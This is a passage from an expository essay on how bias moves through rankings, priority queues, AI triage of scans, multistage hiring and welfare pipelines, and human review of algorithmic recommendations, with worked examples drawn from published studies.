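Some rankings are built from comparisons between pairs of people instead of scores. *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons* (Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner, 2026) examines how bias in these comparisons affects the final ranking. In its model, both groups have the same distribution of true skill, but judges perceive members of one group as less skilled than they are. In one version, people near the top are also more likely to be chosen for further comparisons. A fairness-aware form of PageRank, an algorithm originally used to rank web pages, reduced the bias and made the ranking more accurate. It improved both because, in the model, the gap between the groups is entirely bias. If part of the gap were real, such a correction could lower accuracy.

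### Waiting behind higher-priority cases

In many services, everyone on the list is seen eventually, and the ranking determines only how long each person waits. *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, published in the 1950s, derived the average waits for queues in which urgent items go ahead of routine ones, such as messages on a crowded communication channel.

Suppose one staff member handles cases that arrive at random and are either high or low priority. The staff member finishes the current case before starting another, then takes the longest-waiting high-priority case, or a low-priority one if no high-priority case is waiting. Let ρ₁ be the share of staff time that high-priority cases need, ρ₂ the share that low-priority cases need, and ρ = ρ₁ + ρ₂ the total load. Let *R* be the average time a new arrival waits for the current case to be finished.

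Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, derives the waits by adding up the work that comes before a new case. A high-priority case waits for *R* and for the high-priority cases already in the queue, which take ρ₁*W*₁ on average. So *W*₁ = *R* + ρ₁*W*₁, or

*W*₁ = *R* / (1 − ρ₁).

A low-priority case waits for all of that, for the low-priority cases ahead of it (ρ₂*W*₂), and for every high-priority case that arrives in the meantime and overtakes it (ρ₁*W*₂). This gives

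*W*₂ = *R* / [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)] = *W*₁ / (1 − ρ).

Low-priority cases therefore wait 1/(1 − ρ) times as long as high-priority cases, or ten times as long when staff are busy 90% of the time. The next table assumes that half the load is high priority and that the time each case takes follows an exponential distribution, as is usual in queueing models, with an average of 30 minutes.

| Total load | Wait without priorities | High-priority wait | Low-priority wait | Ratio |
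|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 min | 20 min | 40 min | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 h | 40 min | 3 h 20 min | 5 |
| 0.9 | 4 h 30 min | 49 min | 8 h 11 min | 10 |
| 0.95 | 9 h 30 min | 54 min | 18 h 6 min | 20 |

The high-priority wait nearly triples between the first row and the last but stays under an hour, because high-priority cases wait mainly behind one another. Nearly all the congestion falls on low-priority cases. Their queue shrinks only when staff have spare time, and staff have half as much of it at a load of 0.95 as at 0.9. The longer a low-priority case waits, the more new high-priority arrivals overtake it.

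If the load goes above 1, the low-priority queue grows without limit, while high-priority cases can still get prompt service as long as the load from those cases alone stays well below 1. Staff may then never reach some low-priority cases. For those cases, a label meant to set the order of work has the same effect as a rejection.

Suppose two groups of equal size bring cases to this service, and the model gives high priority to 55% of cases from group A and 45% from group B. With the same model and labels, group B waits an average of two minutes longer than group A at a load of 0.5 and 44 minutes longer at a load of 0.9.

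The share of work that the model marks high priority also affects how long each class waits, though it doesn't change the ratio between the two waits. At a load of 0.9, if high-priority cases made up a tenth of the work, the low class would wait 4 hours 57 minutes, less than half an hour longer than without priorities. If they made up half the work, the low class would wait nearly four hours longer than without priorities.

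Reordering can't shorten the average wait if both classes take equally long to handle. Virtamo gives the general rule, Kleinrock's conservation theorem: the sum of the waits, weighted by each class's load, stays constant, so a shorter wait for one class means a longer wait for another. Triage can still reduce harm, because an hour's delay hurts a patient with a stroke more than one with a sprained wrist. Technion's *Recitation 13*, a set of university course notes, proves that the total harm from waiting is lowest when staff put first the cases with the highest ratio of harm per hour of delay to handling time. The long wait for the low class is justified to the extent that the labels reflect that harm.

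### Triage in radiology

Hospitals use software that flags suspicious scans and moves them up the radiologist's list. Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) modelled such software in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023). They found that it saves patients with the disease it looks for much more time in a busy, short-staffed department than in a quiet one, as the formula would suggest.

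The patients who lose time may also be urgent cases. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) simulated a list of brain scans with three serious conditions: a blocked large artery, subarachnoid bleeding and subdural bleeding. The simulated department had software to detect the blocked artery and subdural bleeding, but not subarachnoid bleeding. Patients with subarachnoid bleeding therefore waited considerably longer than they would have without any software, even though the researchers had ranked their condition as more urgent than subdural bleeding. An evaluation that covered only the two conditions the software targeted would have shown only shorter waits.

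In a simpler simulation with one device, at a load of 0.8, more false alarms eventually reduced the benefit to the target patients and raised the average delay for other patients from under 15 minutes to about 50. These simulations used realistic settings, but the researchers lacked the clinical records to check them against a real department with several devices.

The effect of a flag can also depend on how the hospital displays it. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026) describes a review of 38 studies in which software that reordered the list cut turnaround times by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only showed a notification.

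### When a ranking does little harm

When a service has enough capacity, a low rank adds little waiting time. The Technion notes give an example with ten staff, a load of 0.7 and cases that take a minute on average. The low class waits 7.3 seconds and the high class 2.2 seconds. The low class would also wait 3.3 times as long as the high class with one member of staff, so an auditor who reported only that ratio would make this service look worse than it is.

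More capacity can also help everyone. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists in Singapore report on 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. At least four weeks later, the radiologists reported on the same X-rays from a list sorted by AI, with software that drafted the reports. The median time to write a report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. Average turnaround fell by 94% for critical X-rays and by 89% for normal ones, which the software had put last. Sorting alone could not have shortened turnaround for both groups. However, the radiologists were seeing the X-rays for the second time, and the study timed turnaround from the start of a session, so the percentages don't measure the change in patients' waits.

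A ranking also makes little difference if the main delay is at another stage. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports the LungIMPACT trial, in which hospitals switched AI prioritisation on or off at random by day for 93,326 chest X-rays. According to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. But the median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both arms, and the median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that chance could explain. The 13 hours saved were a small part of a six-week wait, and the trial did not change the later stages.

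Even when capacity is short, an organisation can avoid acting on differences too small to mean anything by sorting cases into a few rough bands and treating everyone in a band as equal. The six software applicants, whose scores run from 0.75 to 0.80, would all be in one band. But someone just below the edge of a band can lose a great deal. The high and low classes in the queue are two rough bands, and at a load of 0.9 the difference between them is more than seven hours. Bands do little harm when falling into the lower one has mild consequences, or when few cases have scores near the edge.

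Staff also need a way to order the people within a band. Alphabetical order favours the same people every time, and order of arrival favours those who heard about the vacancy first. A fresh random order for each employer gives all six applicants the same expected attention and is only slightly less useful to employers. Singh and Joachims measure usefulness by weighting each applicant's score by the attention the applicant receives, and by that measure a random order is 0.8% worse than the strict ranking. One employer filling one job still sees somebody first and somebody last, so a random order gives applicants an equal chance at each position but not equal attention.

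## Why stages that are fair alone can be unfair together

The invented firm's impact ratios were 0.82 for shortlisting, 0.81 for interviewing and 1 for hiring, but the ratio for the whole process was 0.67, because the ratios of successive stages multiply.

The next table follows 1,000 applicants from each of two groups through three stages, each with a ratio of 0.85.

| Stage | Group A passing | Group A left | Group B passing | Group B left | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
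|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 40% | 400 | 34% | 340 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Test | 50% | 200 | 42.5% | 145 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Interview | 50% | 100 | 42.5% | 61 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

The process as a whole falls well short of the four-fifths rule even though every stage passes it. A process with three equally uneven stages would need a ratio of about 0.93 at each stage to keep the final ratio at 0.8, and one with five would need about 0.96.

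The calculation assumes that each percentage is a share of the people who reached that stage. If these shares are *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ for group A and *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ for group B, the chances of passing all three stages are *a*₁*a*₂*a*₃ and *b*₁*b*₂*b*₃, and the final ratio is (*b*₁/*a*₁)(*b*₂/*a*₂)(*b*₃/*a*₃). Ratios based on the share of original applicants who remain, like those in the last column, already include the earlier stages, so multiplying them would count early losses more than once.

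The same group also has to be in the denominator at every stage. An impact ratio always puts the group with the highest selection rate there, so it doesn't show which group had the lower rate. If one stage selects women at 0.8 times the rate of men and the next selects men at 0.8 times the rate of women, the two gaps cancel, although both stages have an impact ratio of 0.8.

### Testing a stage on everyone or on those who reach it

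A component audit may test a stage on a sample of all applicants instead of the people who would reach it. The results are then of very little use for judging the whole pipeline.

Suppose a résumé screen and a skills test each pass half of group A and half of group B when run on everybody. In group A, the same people pass both, so half the group gets through. In group B, everyone who passes the screen fails the test, so nobody gets through. Each stage alone has a perfect impact ratio of 1, but the pipeline has a ratio of 0. If the two results were unrelated in group B, a quarter of the group would get through and the pipeline's ratio would be 0.5. Running the test only on people who passed the screen would reveal the problem, because the test would pass all of them in group A and none in group B.

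Dwork and Ilvento (2018) showed in *Fairness Under Composition* that, in general, a system need not be fair just because each of its components is fair in isolation. They also showed that components that look unfair can make a fair system. They conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system isn't enough to tell whether the system is fair.

In one of their examples, two advertisers compete for a single space on a web page. An employer has a 60% chance of bidding to show a job advertisement to each of two equally qualified people. A grocery company, which wins whenever both bid, has a 50% chance of bidding for the first person and a 10% chance for the second. The first person therefore has a 30% chance of seeing the job advertisement, and the second has a 54% chance. The employer treated them identically, and the grocery company may have had good reason to think that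 the first person buys more groceries.

### When the stages judge different qualifications

Bower and colleagues worked out what happens to equal opportunity across two stages, using a version of it that lets an employer compensate for known bias. A decision satisfies (1+ε)-equal opportunity if

(1 + ε) × P(selected | qualified, majority) ≤ P(selected | qualified, minority).

Qualified people from the minority must have at least the same chance as qualified people from the majority when ε = 0, and at least a 10% higher chance when ε = 0.1.

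Nobody gets hired without an interview, so for a qualified person in either group,

P(hired) = P(interviewed) × P(hired | interviewed).

If the first factor is at least 1 + ε times as large for the minority as for the majority, and the second is at least 1 + δ times as large, then the minority's chance of being hired is at least (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times the majority's. The same bound holds when ε and δ are negative. If both are −0.15, qualified minority applicants are guaranteed only about 0.72 times the majority's chance.

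A preference therefore has the same expected effect at either stage. In the paper's example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants are equally qualified, and the company has 20 interviews and two jobs. If it triples minority applicants' relative chance of an interview, it interviews 15 majority and 5 minority applicants and hires 1.5 and 0.5 on average. If it applies the preference at the hiring stage instead, it interviews 18 and 2 but still hires 1.5 and 0.5. If it triples minority applicants' relative chance of an interview and then cuts their relative chance of being hired to a third, it hires 1.8 and 0.2, the same as with no preference.

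The result requires "qualified" to mean able to do the job at both stages. But an interview stage usually judges something else, such as the quality of a résumé. Bower and colleagues point out that a good worker may have a poor résumé because nobody taught them how to write one.

Suppose each group has 100 people who could do the job well. In group A, 80 of them have a good résumé, and in group B only 40 do. The employer interviews half of the people with good résumés, whatever their group, and then hires half of the good workers it interviews.

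| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Could do the job | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, have a good résumé | 80 | 40 |
| Of these, get an interview | 40 | 20 |
| Of these, get the job | 20 | 10 |

Both stages provide equal opportunity by their own standards. Everyone with a good résumé has a 50% chance of an interview, and every good worker at an interview has a 50% chance of the job. But a good worker from group B is half as likely to be hired as one from group A. The whole gap comes from the difference between having a good résumé and being able to do the job, which neither stage's fairness test measures.

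Bower and colleagues consider the condition reasonable when one organisation runs both stages and can judge the first stage by the aims of the second. The condition is harder to meet when separate organisations run them, because the organisation running the first stage may have different aims and may never learn who turned out to be a good employee.

### What a later stage can't repair

The employer in this example could still make its final numbers equal by hiring all 20 of the good workers it interviewed from group B and 20 of the 40 from group A. But a good worker interviewed from group B would then be twice as likely to be hired as one from group A, and the law restricts such unequal treatment. Hiring this way also wouldn't help the 80 good workers from group B who never got an interview, because the extra jobs would go to people who had already passed the first stage.

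Even this repair has a limit, because a stage can select only from the people who reach it. If only five good workers from group B had reached the interview, hiring all of them would still leave the group 15 short. Bower and colleagues therefore advise getting the first stage right. Search software has the same weakness. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that if the component that first gathers documents leaves one out, no later stage can recover it.

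### When the outcome depends on who else was selected

In the examples so far, an applicant's result at a later stage doesn't depend on who else reached that stage. In many pipelines it does, because the later stage picks the best of whoever is left. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies this case for a company that hires a team and later promotes somebody from it. The paper calls the selected group a cohort.

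Their standard is individual fairness, which requires that similar people have similar chances. It relies on an agreed measure *D*(*u*, *v*), between 0 and 1, of how much two people *u* and *v* differ for the task in question. The first stage is fair if the two people's chances of selection differ by no more than *D*(*u*, *v*). The second stage gives each member of cohort *C* a score, *f*(*C*, *u*), such as the chance of promotion. It is fair within the cohort if, for any two members,

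|*f*(*C*, *u*) − *f*(*C*, *v*)| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*).

This places no limit on how differently the second stage treats people in different cohorts, and the paper's counterexample relies on this. Suppose 20 equally able applicants are divided in advance into four teams of five. The company hires one team at random, so everyone has a 25% chance of being hired. It later promotes all five members if it hired the first team, and nobody if it hired any other. Both stages are perfectly fair by these definitions, because the first gives everyone the same chance and the second treats all members of a team alike. But only members of the first team can ever be promoted, even though all 20 applicants are equally able.

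Before the company chooses a team, the difference is smaller, 25% versus 0%. Dwork and colleagues discuss both ways of measuring it. They imagine a company that prints the chance of promotion on its job offers. Two similar candidates could be equally likely to get an offer but see very different numbers on their offers. They suggest that the chance given that a person is hired may be the better measure when promotion comes long after hiring, and that the chance over the whole process may be better when an interview immediately follows a résumé screen.

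Unfairness builds up gradually in ordinary repeated decisions, as with the ratios of 0.85, but when later treatment depends on the cohort, two stages that each pass a fairness test exactly can together produce a gap of any size.

#### The promotion example

In a less artificial example from the paper, a company has two teams of five and expects to promote one person from each. It favours the best-qualified people as strongly as it can while keeping the differences within each team fair.

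| Team 1 | Qualification | Chance of promotion | Team 2 | Qualification | Chance of promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | 35% | Frank | 0.8 | 57% |
| Eve | 0.8 | 35% | George | 0.6 | 36% |
| Bob | 0.7 | 25% | Julia | 0.3 | 7% |
| Charlie | 0.5 | 5% | Ivan | 0.2 | 0% |
| Dan | 0.2 | 0% | Harriet | 0.1 | 0% |

Alice and Frank are equally qualified, but Frank has a much better chance because Alice has to compete with Eve. George has a slightly better chance than Alice despite being less qualified.

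A company can unintentionally create a gap between groups this way. Suppose it has had trouble keeping minority staff, so it puts its most talented minority recruits on the same team for mutual support and spreads talented majority recruits across the other teams. The minority recruits then compete with each other, like Alice and Eve, while each majority recruit stands out, like Frank. If those two teams were typical, the impact ratio for promoting equally talented people would be 0.61.

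Splitting up the talented minority recruits, so that each is the only strong member of a team, solves this problem but can create another. If the company pays everyone on a team the same bonus, based on the team's average performance, people on weaker teams earn less. In the paper's example, each member of Alice's team would get 60 and each member of Frank's would get 40. So whether a way of forming teams is fair depends on a pay or promotion policy that the company may not have chosen yet.

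Auditing each stage separately would miss all of this. The hiring audit would show that similar applicants had similar chances of joining a team, and the promotion audit would show that each team's best members had the best chances. Comparing the average quality of teams wouldn't be enough either, because a company could match each minority recruit with a slightly stronger majority colleague on the same team, so that the minority recruits almost never came first. An auditor has to compare equally qualified people on different teams.

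The problem can also arise without teams. If a recruiter interviews the best two applicants from each day's batch, an applicant's chances depend on who else applied that day, and a fairness check within each batch would not detect this. Dwork and colleagues also designed selection methods that stay fair under a range of later policies.

### Are these only worst cases?

The counterexamples prove that stages that are fair alone can be unfair together, but neither *Fairness Under Composition* nor its successor estimates how often this happens among real employers. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still concludes from this line of work that the analysis of bias should cover a system "as a whole, not by pieces".

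In *Practical Compositional Fairness*, Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019) at Google studied recommender systems, which often rank items by multiplying scores from several models. Their counterexample uses four books, two by white authors and two by non-white authors.

| Author | Predicted chance of a click | Predicted rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| non-white | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| non-white | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
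| white | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| white | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Either model alone ranks one book from each group in the top half of the list, but ranking by the product of the two scores puts both books by white authors first. Each book by a non-white author has one very high score and one very low score, which gives a lower product than the two middling scores of each book by a white author.

Wang and colleagues then proved that such reversals can't happen under certain conditions. For two models and a measure that compares the top and bottom halves of the list, a sufficient condition is that the logarithms of the scores, and their sums, are distributed symmetrically in each group. Two groups with the same median on each model then also have the same median on the combined score.

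They also examined a large recommender system in use, in which one model predicted clicks and two predicted satisfaction. They took pairs of items, one from each group, where the user had clicked one of the two, and measured how often the system ranked the clicked item higher. The rate was 59% when the clicked item came from one group and 74% when it came from the other, a gap of 0.155. In simulations, correcting one model left a gap of 0.07 to 0.13, and correcting all three separately reduced it to about 0.02. When the researchers retrained the models, the gap was at least 0.067 after correcting any single model and 0.013 after correcting all three.

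This is good evidence that the worst case is not typical, at least for systems of this type. Most of the models' scores in this system were correlated, which makes the conditions easier to meet. In a test on artificial data where one group's two scores moved in opposite directions, correcting both models reduced the gap only from 0.54 to 0.25. When the scores were independent, the same correction almost eliminated the gap.

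The Google recommender is also only loosely comparable to hiring or welfare. The recommender multiplied scores for every item before ranking any of them, so no item dropped out between models. A hiring pipeline removes people at each stage, and later stages often compare the remaining candidates with each other. The Google results therefore address the objection about combining scores better than the one about cohorts.

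### When fair stages are enough

If each stage of a filtering pipeline is exactly fair to the people who reach it, the pipeline's final result is also fair. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) proves this for both equal selection rates and equal opportunity. This holds because the ratios at each stage multiply, and if they all equal 1, so does their product. The equal opportunity result holds only if every stage uses the same final definition of a qualified person, and the résumé example did not meet that condition.

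When each stage is only approximately fair, the guarantee weakens with every stage. Suppose that at each of four stages, the same group's pass rate among those who reach the stage is at least 0.95 times the other group's. Its overall pass rate is then guaranteed only to be at least 0.81 times the other group's.

Dwork and colleagues found that individual fairness is preserved if the later stage ignores the rest of the cohort. An interviewer who marks each candidate against a fixed standard meets this sufficient condition, provided similar candidates get similar marks, but one who has to pick the best of the day's candidates does not.

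Giving everybody the same tests doesn't guarantee the same outcomes. Suppose a test classifies people correctly 90% of the time in group A but 70% of the time in group B, and an employer hires those who pass it twice. If the errors are independent, the employer hires 81% of qualified people in group A and 49% in group B, along with 1% of unqualified people in group A and 9% in group B. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019) proves that when tests are noisier for one group than another, an employer can't get the same outcomes for both groups using the same number of tests and the same decision rule.

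Requiring fairness at every stage can also reduce the share of selected people who are qualified. Emelianov and colleagues compared this requirement with a rule that only the final selection must be fair, using three standard datasets and a two-stage process. In some cases, the share of selected people who were qualified was up to 1.6 times as high under the less restrictive rule. That rule lets the selector pass unequal shares of the two groups at the first stage, when little is known about anyone, and correct the imbalance at the second, when more is known. The calculation assumed that the selector knew exactly how people's features related to their quality, but no employer has this knowledge.

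However, the most precise rule with a fair final result was sometimes very unfair at an intermediate stage. This matters most when the intermediate stage is itself a burden. The paper mentions police stops that lead to progressively closer investigation. Equal arrest rates at the end would not make up for the harm to a group whose innocent members the police had stopped and searched more often.

### Measurements from real systems

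*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) measured how a disparity passed through a two-stage process run by people. In Michigan, staff on a telephone hotline decide which reports of child abuse or neglect need an investigation and pass on about 60%. An investigator then visits the family and decides whether to place the child in foster care. The study covered more than 200,000 reports between 2008 and 2019. Reports went to hotline staff and investigators more or less at random, which let the researchers compare Black and white children who faced the same risk of further maltreatment at home.

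| Decision | Difference for Black children, in percentage points | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline passes on the report | +5 | +8% |
| Investigator places the child in care | +1.7 | +50% |
| Whole process | +1.1 | +55% |

The hotline's gap is the largest in percentage points, but it contributed much less to the final result than the investigators' decisions did, because hotline staff pass on most reports and investigators place few children. Baron and colleagues attribute 13% to 19% of the overall disparity to the hotline and the rest to investigators. Multiplying the two relative differences gives 1.08 × 1.50 = 1.62, fairly close to the measured 1.55. We shouldn't expect an exact match, because each figure averages over children at different levels of risk.

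The investigators could have offset the first gap, but they widened it. They saw nearly everything the hotline staff had seen, and they had up to 30 days to decide, while a hotline call lasts about 15 minutes.

It is less obvious which children the disparity harmed. It was concentrated among children at real risk. Hotline staff and investigators together sent 8.5% of the Black children in this group into care, compared with 4.5% of the white children. Baron and colleagues suggest that the system may be failing to protect white children in dangerous homes, because earlier research in Michigan found that children at such risk did better in care. Their measure of risk is a proxy, usually whether a child left at home was the subject of another investigation within six months.

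Disparities can also shrink from one stage to the next. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited a seven-stage service in which Barcelona's public employment agency searches a commercial database and draws up shortlists for employers. The data contained about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs. For full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, an impact ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs, the ratio slightly favoured women. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant. Differences between age groups were also smaller at hiring than at shortlisting.

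The gap grew between stages for candidates from other EU countries, who were shortlisted at 0.57 times the rate of Spanish candidates and forwarded to employers at 0.39 times the rate. If everyone forwarded came from a shortlist, the ratio at the forwarding stage alone was 0.68, and the two stages' ratios multiply to give 0.39. Galdón-Clavell treats this result as indicative only. The data didn't include qualifications, experience or language skills, and 14.5% of records lacked a country of origin. The near-equal hiring of men and women also needs caution, because the agency doesn't systematically track what employers decide after receiving a shortlist.

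## What human reviewers do with a model's recommendation

Many organisations count on a person to catch a model's mistakes. In hiring, for example, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. But doctors at the American hospital barely corrected the cost-based ranking, and investigators in Michigan widened a racial gap that they could have narrowed. How much reviewers correct depends partly on which cases they see and how hard it is to disagree with the model.

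### Which cases arrive, and what it costs to disagree

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes automation bias as following a tool's recommendation despite available information that it is wrong. This leads to errors of commission, where someone acts on a mistaken recommendation, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. A reviewer who sees only the flagged cases can avoid errors of commission but not errors of omission. At the invented firm, the errors of omission include leaving the 120 qualified people off the shortlist.

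Recruiters may not notice how much AI has shaped a case before it reaches them. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. One said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants that her résumé-screening bot approved. She still felt in control because the bot did only what she told it to do. Others had AI write interview questions and scoring guides, or summarise interviews for the hiring manager. One of them said that people very rarely went back to the transcript. The study relied on recruiters' own accounts and did not measure whether good candidates lost out.

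When a case arrives with a score, the score can act as an anchor that the reviewer's own judgement tends to stay near. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommending that those with low scores avoid jail and prison. Defendants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so a sudden change in sentencing there probably comes from the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

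Judges also seem to have treated the absence of a recommendation as a reason to be harsher. The policy was meant only to lower sentences for nonviolent offenders, yet their overall incarceration rate stayed the same, so any leniency toward defendants with low scores must have been offset by harsher treatment of those without them.

Disagreeing with a recommendation may also take effort or carry a risk. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff need a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-scoring cases uninvestigated. Judges have to consider whether they might be blamed for a mistake. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that a mistake is visible only when the decision was lenient. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see the error, but nobody finds out whether a person held in jail would have behaved well.

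A change in Kentucky's bail law shows how a recommendation can shift blame for a bad outcome. Judges there already heard whether a defendant was at low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being arrested again. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges set no money bail, a sum defendants must pay to leave jail before trial, for those at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, but lenient decisions in these cases rose by about half. Some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the new law required them to consider them. After accounting for that possibility, Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, attributes a 30% to 40% rise in lenient decisions near the cut-off to the recommendation itself. The likely reason is that judges who followed it could share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature.

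Reviewers can also create a disparity by overriding the model more often for one group than for another. Suppose a benefits agency's model flags 100 people from each of two equally large groups for a fraud investigation. Staff examine every flag and dismiss 30 in group A and 10 in group B. The model flagged the groups equally, but the agency investigates group B about 1.3 times as often as group A. The difference may be justified if more of the flags in group A were mistaken. The agency's overall override rate of 20% would not reveal the difference.

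### An experiment with biased hiring recommendations

Wilson and colleagues tested how people respond to biased recommendations. They recruited Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and asked them to choose candidates to interview. The final data cover 528 participants and 1,526 scenarios in 16 occupations. Eight were high-status jobs paying roughly $110,000 to $135,000 a year, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager. The other eight, such as housekeeper and usher, paid $30,000 to $35,000.

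In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, then filled three interview places. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the comparison. Names and memberships of student and cultural groups signalled race. Earlier raters had judged the four work histories to be of similar quality. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose that person. In every remaining scenario, candidates of one race therefore got two places and those of the other got one.

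Participants first chose candidates without AI, then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. Neutral recommendations named one candidate from each racial group, while severely biased ones named two from the same group. To set the moderate level, the researchers ran résumés through three real language models and measured how often the models favored white candidates. They also reversed the bias for some participants.

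The table shows how often white candidates got two of the three places, as estimated by the study's statistical model.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | Participants, high-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | about 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | about 25% | 25% | 23% |
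| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 14% |

Participants copied moderate bias almost exactly, in either direction. They resisted severe bias a little, and their choices differed significantly from the AI's only in that case. Most of the shifts away from their unaided choices were statistically significant, but the fall from 41% to 23% in low-status jobs was not.

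A figure of 90% means that white candidates got an average of 1.9 of the three interview places, not 90% of them, because each group always got at least one. Each white candidate had a 95% chance of an interview and each non-white candidate a 55% chance, which gives an impact ratio of 0.58. Moderate bias towards white candidates, at the level measured in real models, produces a ratio of 0.71 for high-status jobs. Both ratios are well below four-fifths, even though a person made every choice.

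Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were still influenced by them. In this group, severe bias favouring non-white candidates made a white majority in high-status jobs 44.6 percentage points less likely. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched the stereotype of white people in high-status jobs and others in low-status ones, but by 49% when it went against that stereotype. People may find it easier to resist a bias they recognise, but this part of the analysis was exploratory.

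Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking it first raised the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs by about 13%. In the comparison with Asian candidates, it lowered the preference for them in low-status jobs by a similar amount. The University of Washington, where most of the researchers work, reported that "bias dropped 13%", but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Overall, the effect of task order differed between high-status and low-status jobs, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices, so any benefit may have come from being reminded of stereotypes.

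The experiment is good evidence about decisions between closely matched candidates. Four equally good candidates were competing for three places, so following the AI did not lower the quality of the selection, and a participant might reasonably have used it to break a tie. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the study does not show whether people would reject a clearly bad recommendation. Each participant saw each level of bias only once, and a single moderately biased recommendation does not look biased. A recruiter who sees hundreds of recommendations might notice the pattern, or might stop checking them.

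The participants were online volunteers choosing among invented candidates. They answered to no employer and would not have to work with the people they chose. Most were not professional recruiters, though previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, and they dropped 429 scenarios because they had set some of the rates incorrectly in the first wave. The results show that human review can fail to remove a model's bias, but the exact percentages may not carry over to a recruitment office.

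### Judges who followed the score for some defendants

Judges disagree with recommendations much more freely than Wilson's participants did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on risk scores in criminal courts and conclude that the scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. Much of the detailed evidence is old and concerns simple tools. For example, Kentucky's score in 2011 added up points for answers to 12 yes-or-no questions.

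Before Kentucky introduced its bail recommendation, judges gave Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk similar rates of lenient bail. Afterwards, white defendants in this group were about 10 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Albright (2024), in an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation raised lenient bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The overall gap in lenient bail was 9.3 points. If judges had followed every recommendation, a gap of 3.3 points would have remained, because more Black defendants had high scores.

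Albright's analysis suggests that the racial difference arose mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for everybody. The Intercept (2020) had earlier quoted Stevenson as giving a different explanation, that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for a white defendant and higher risk for a Black one. When Albright allowed each judge to have a separate response, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. An audit that looked for unequal treatment within each judge's cases could therefore miss most of a statewide disparity. The study could not establish why these judges responded less, but they may have had more experience or faced more competitive elections.

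In Virginia, judges' discretion helped young defendants and may have hurt another group. Judges kept 44% of defendants with low risk scores out of jail and prison, and 16% of those with high scores. Among defendants with similar scores and sentencing guidelines, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid incarceration. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more, but many judges also see it as a reason for mercy. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the scores increased young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have increased it by 15 if judges had always followed the recommendations.

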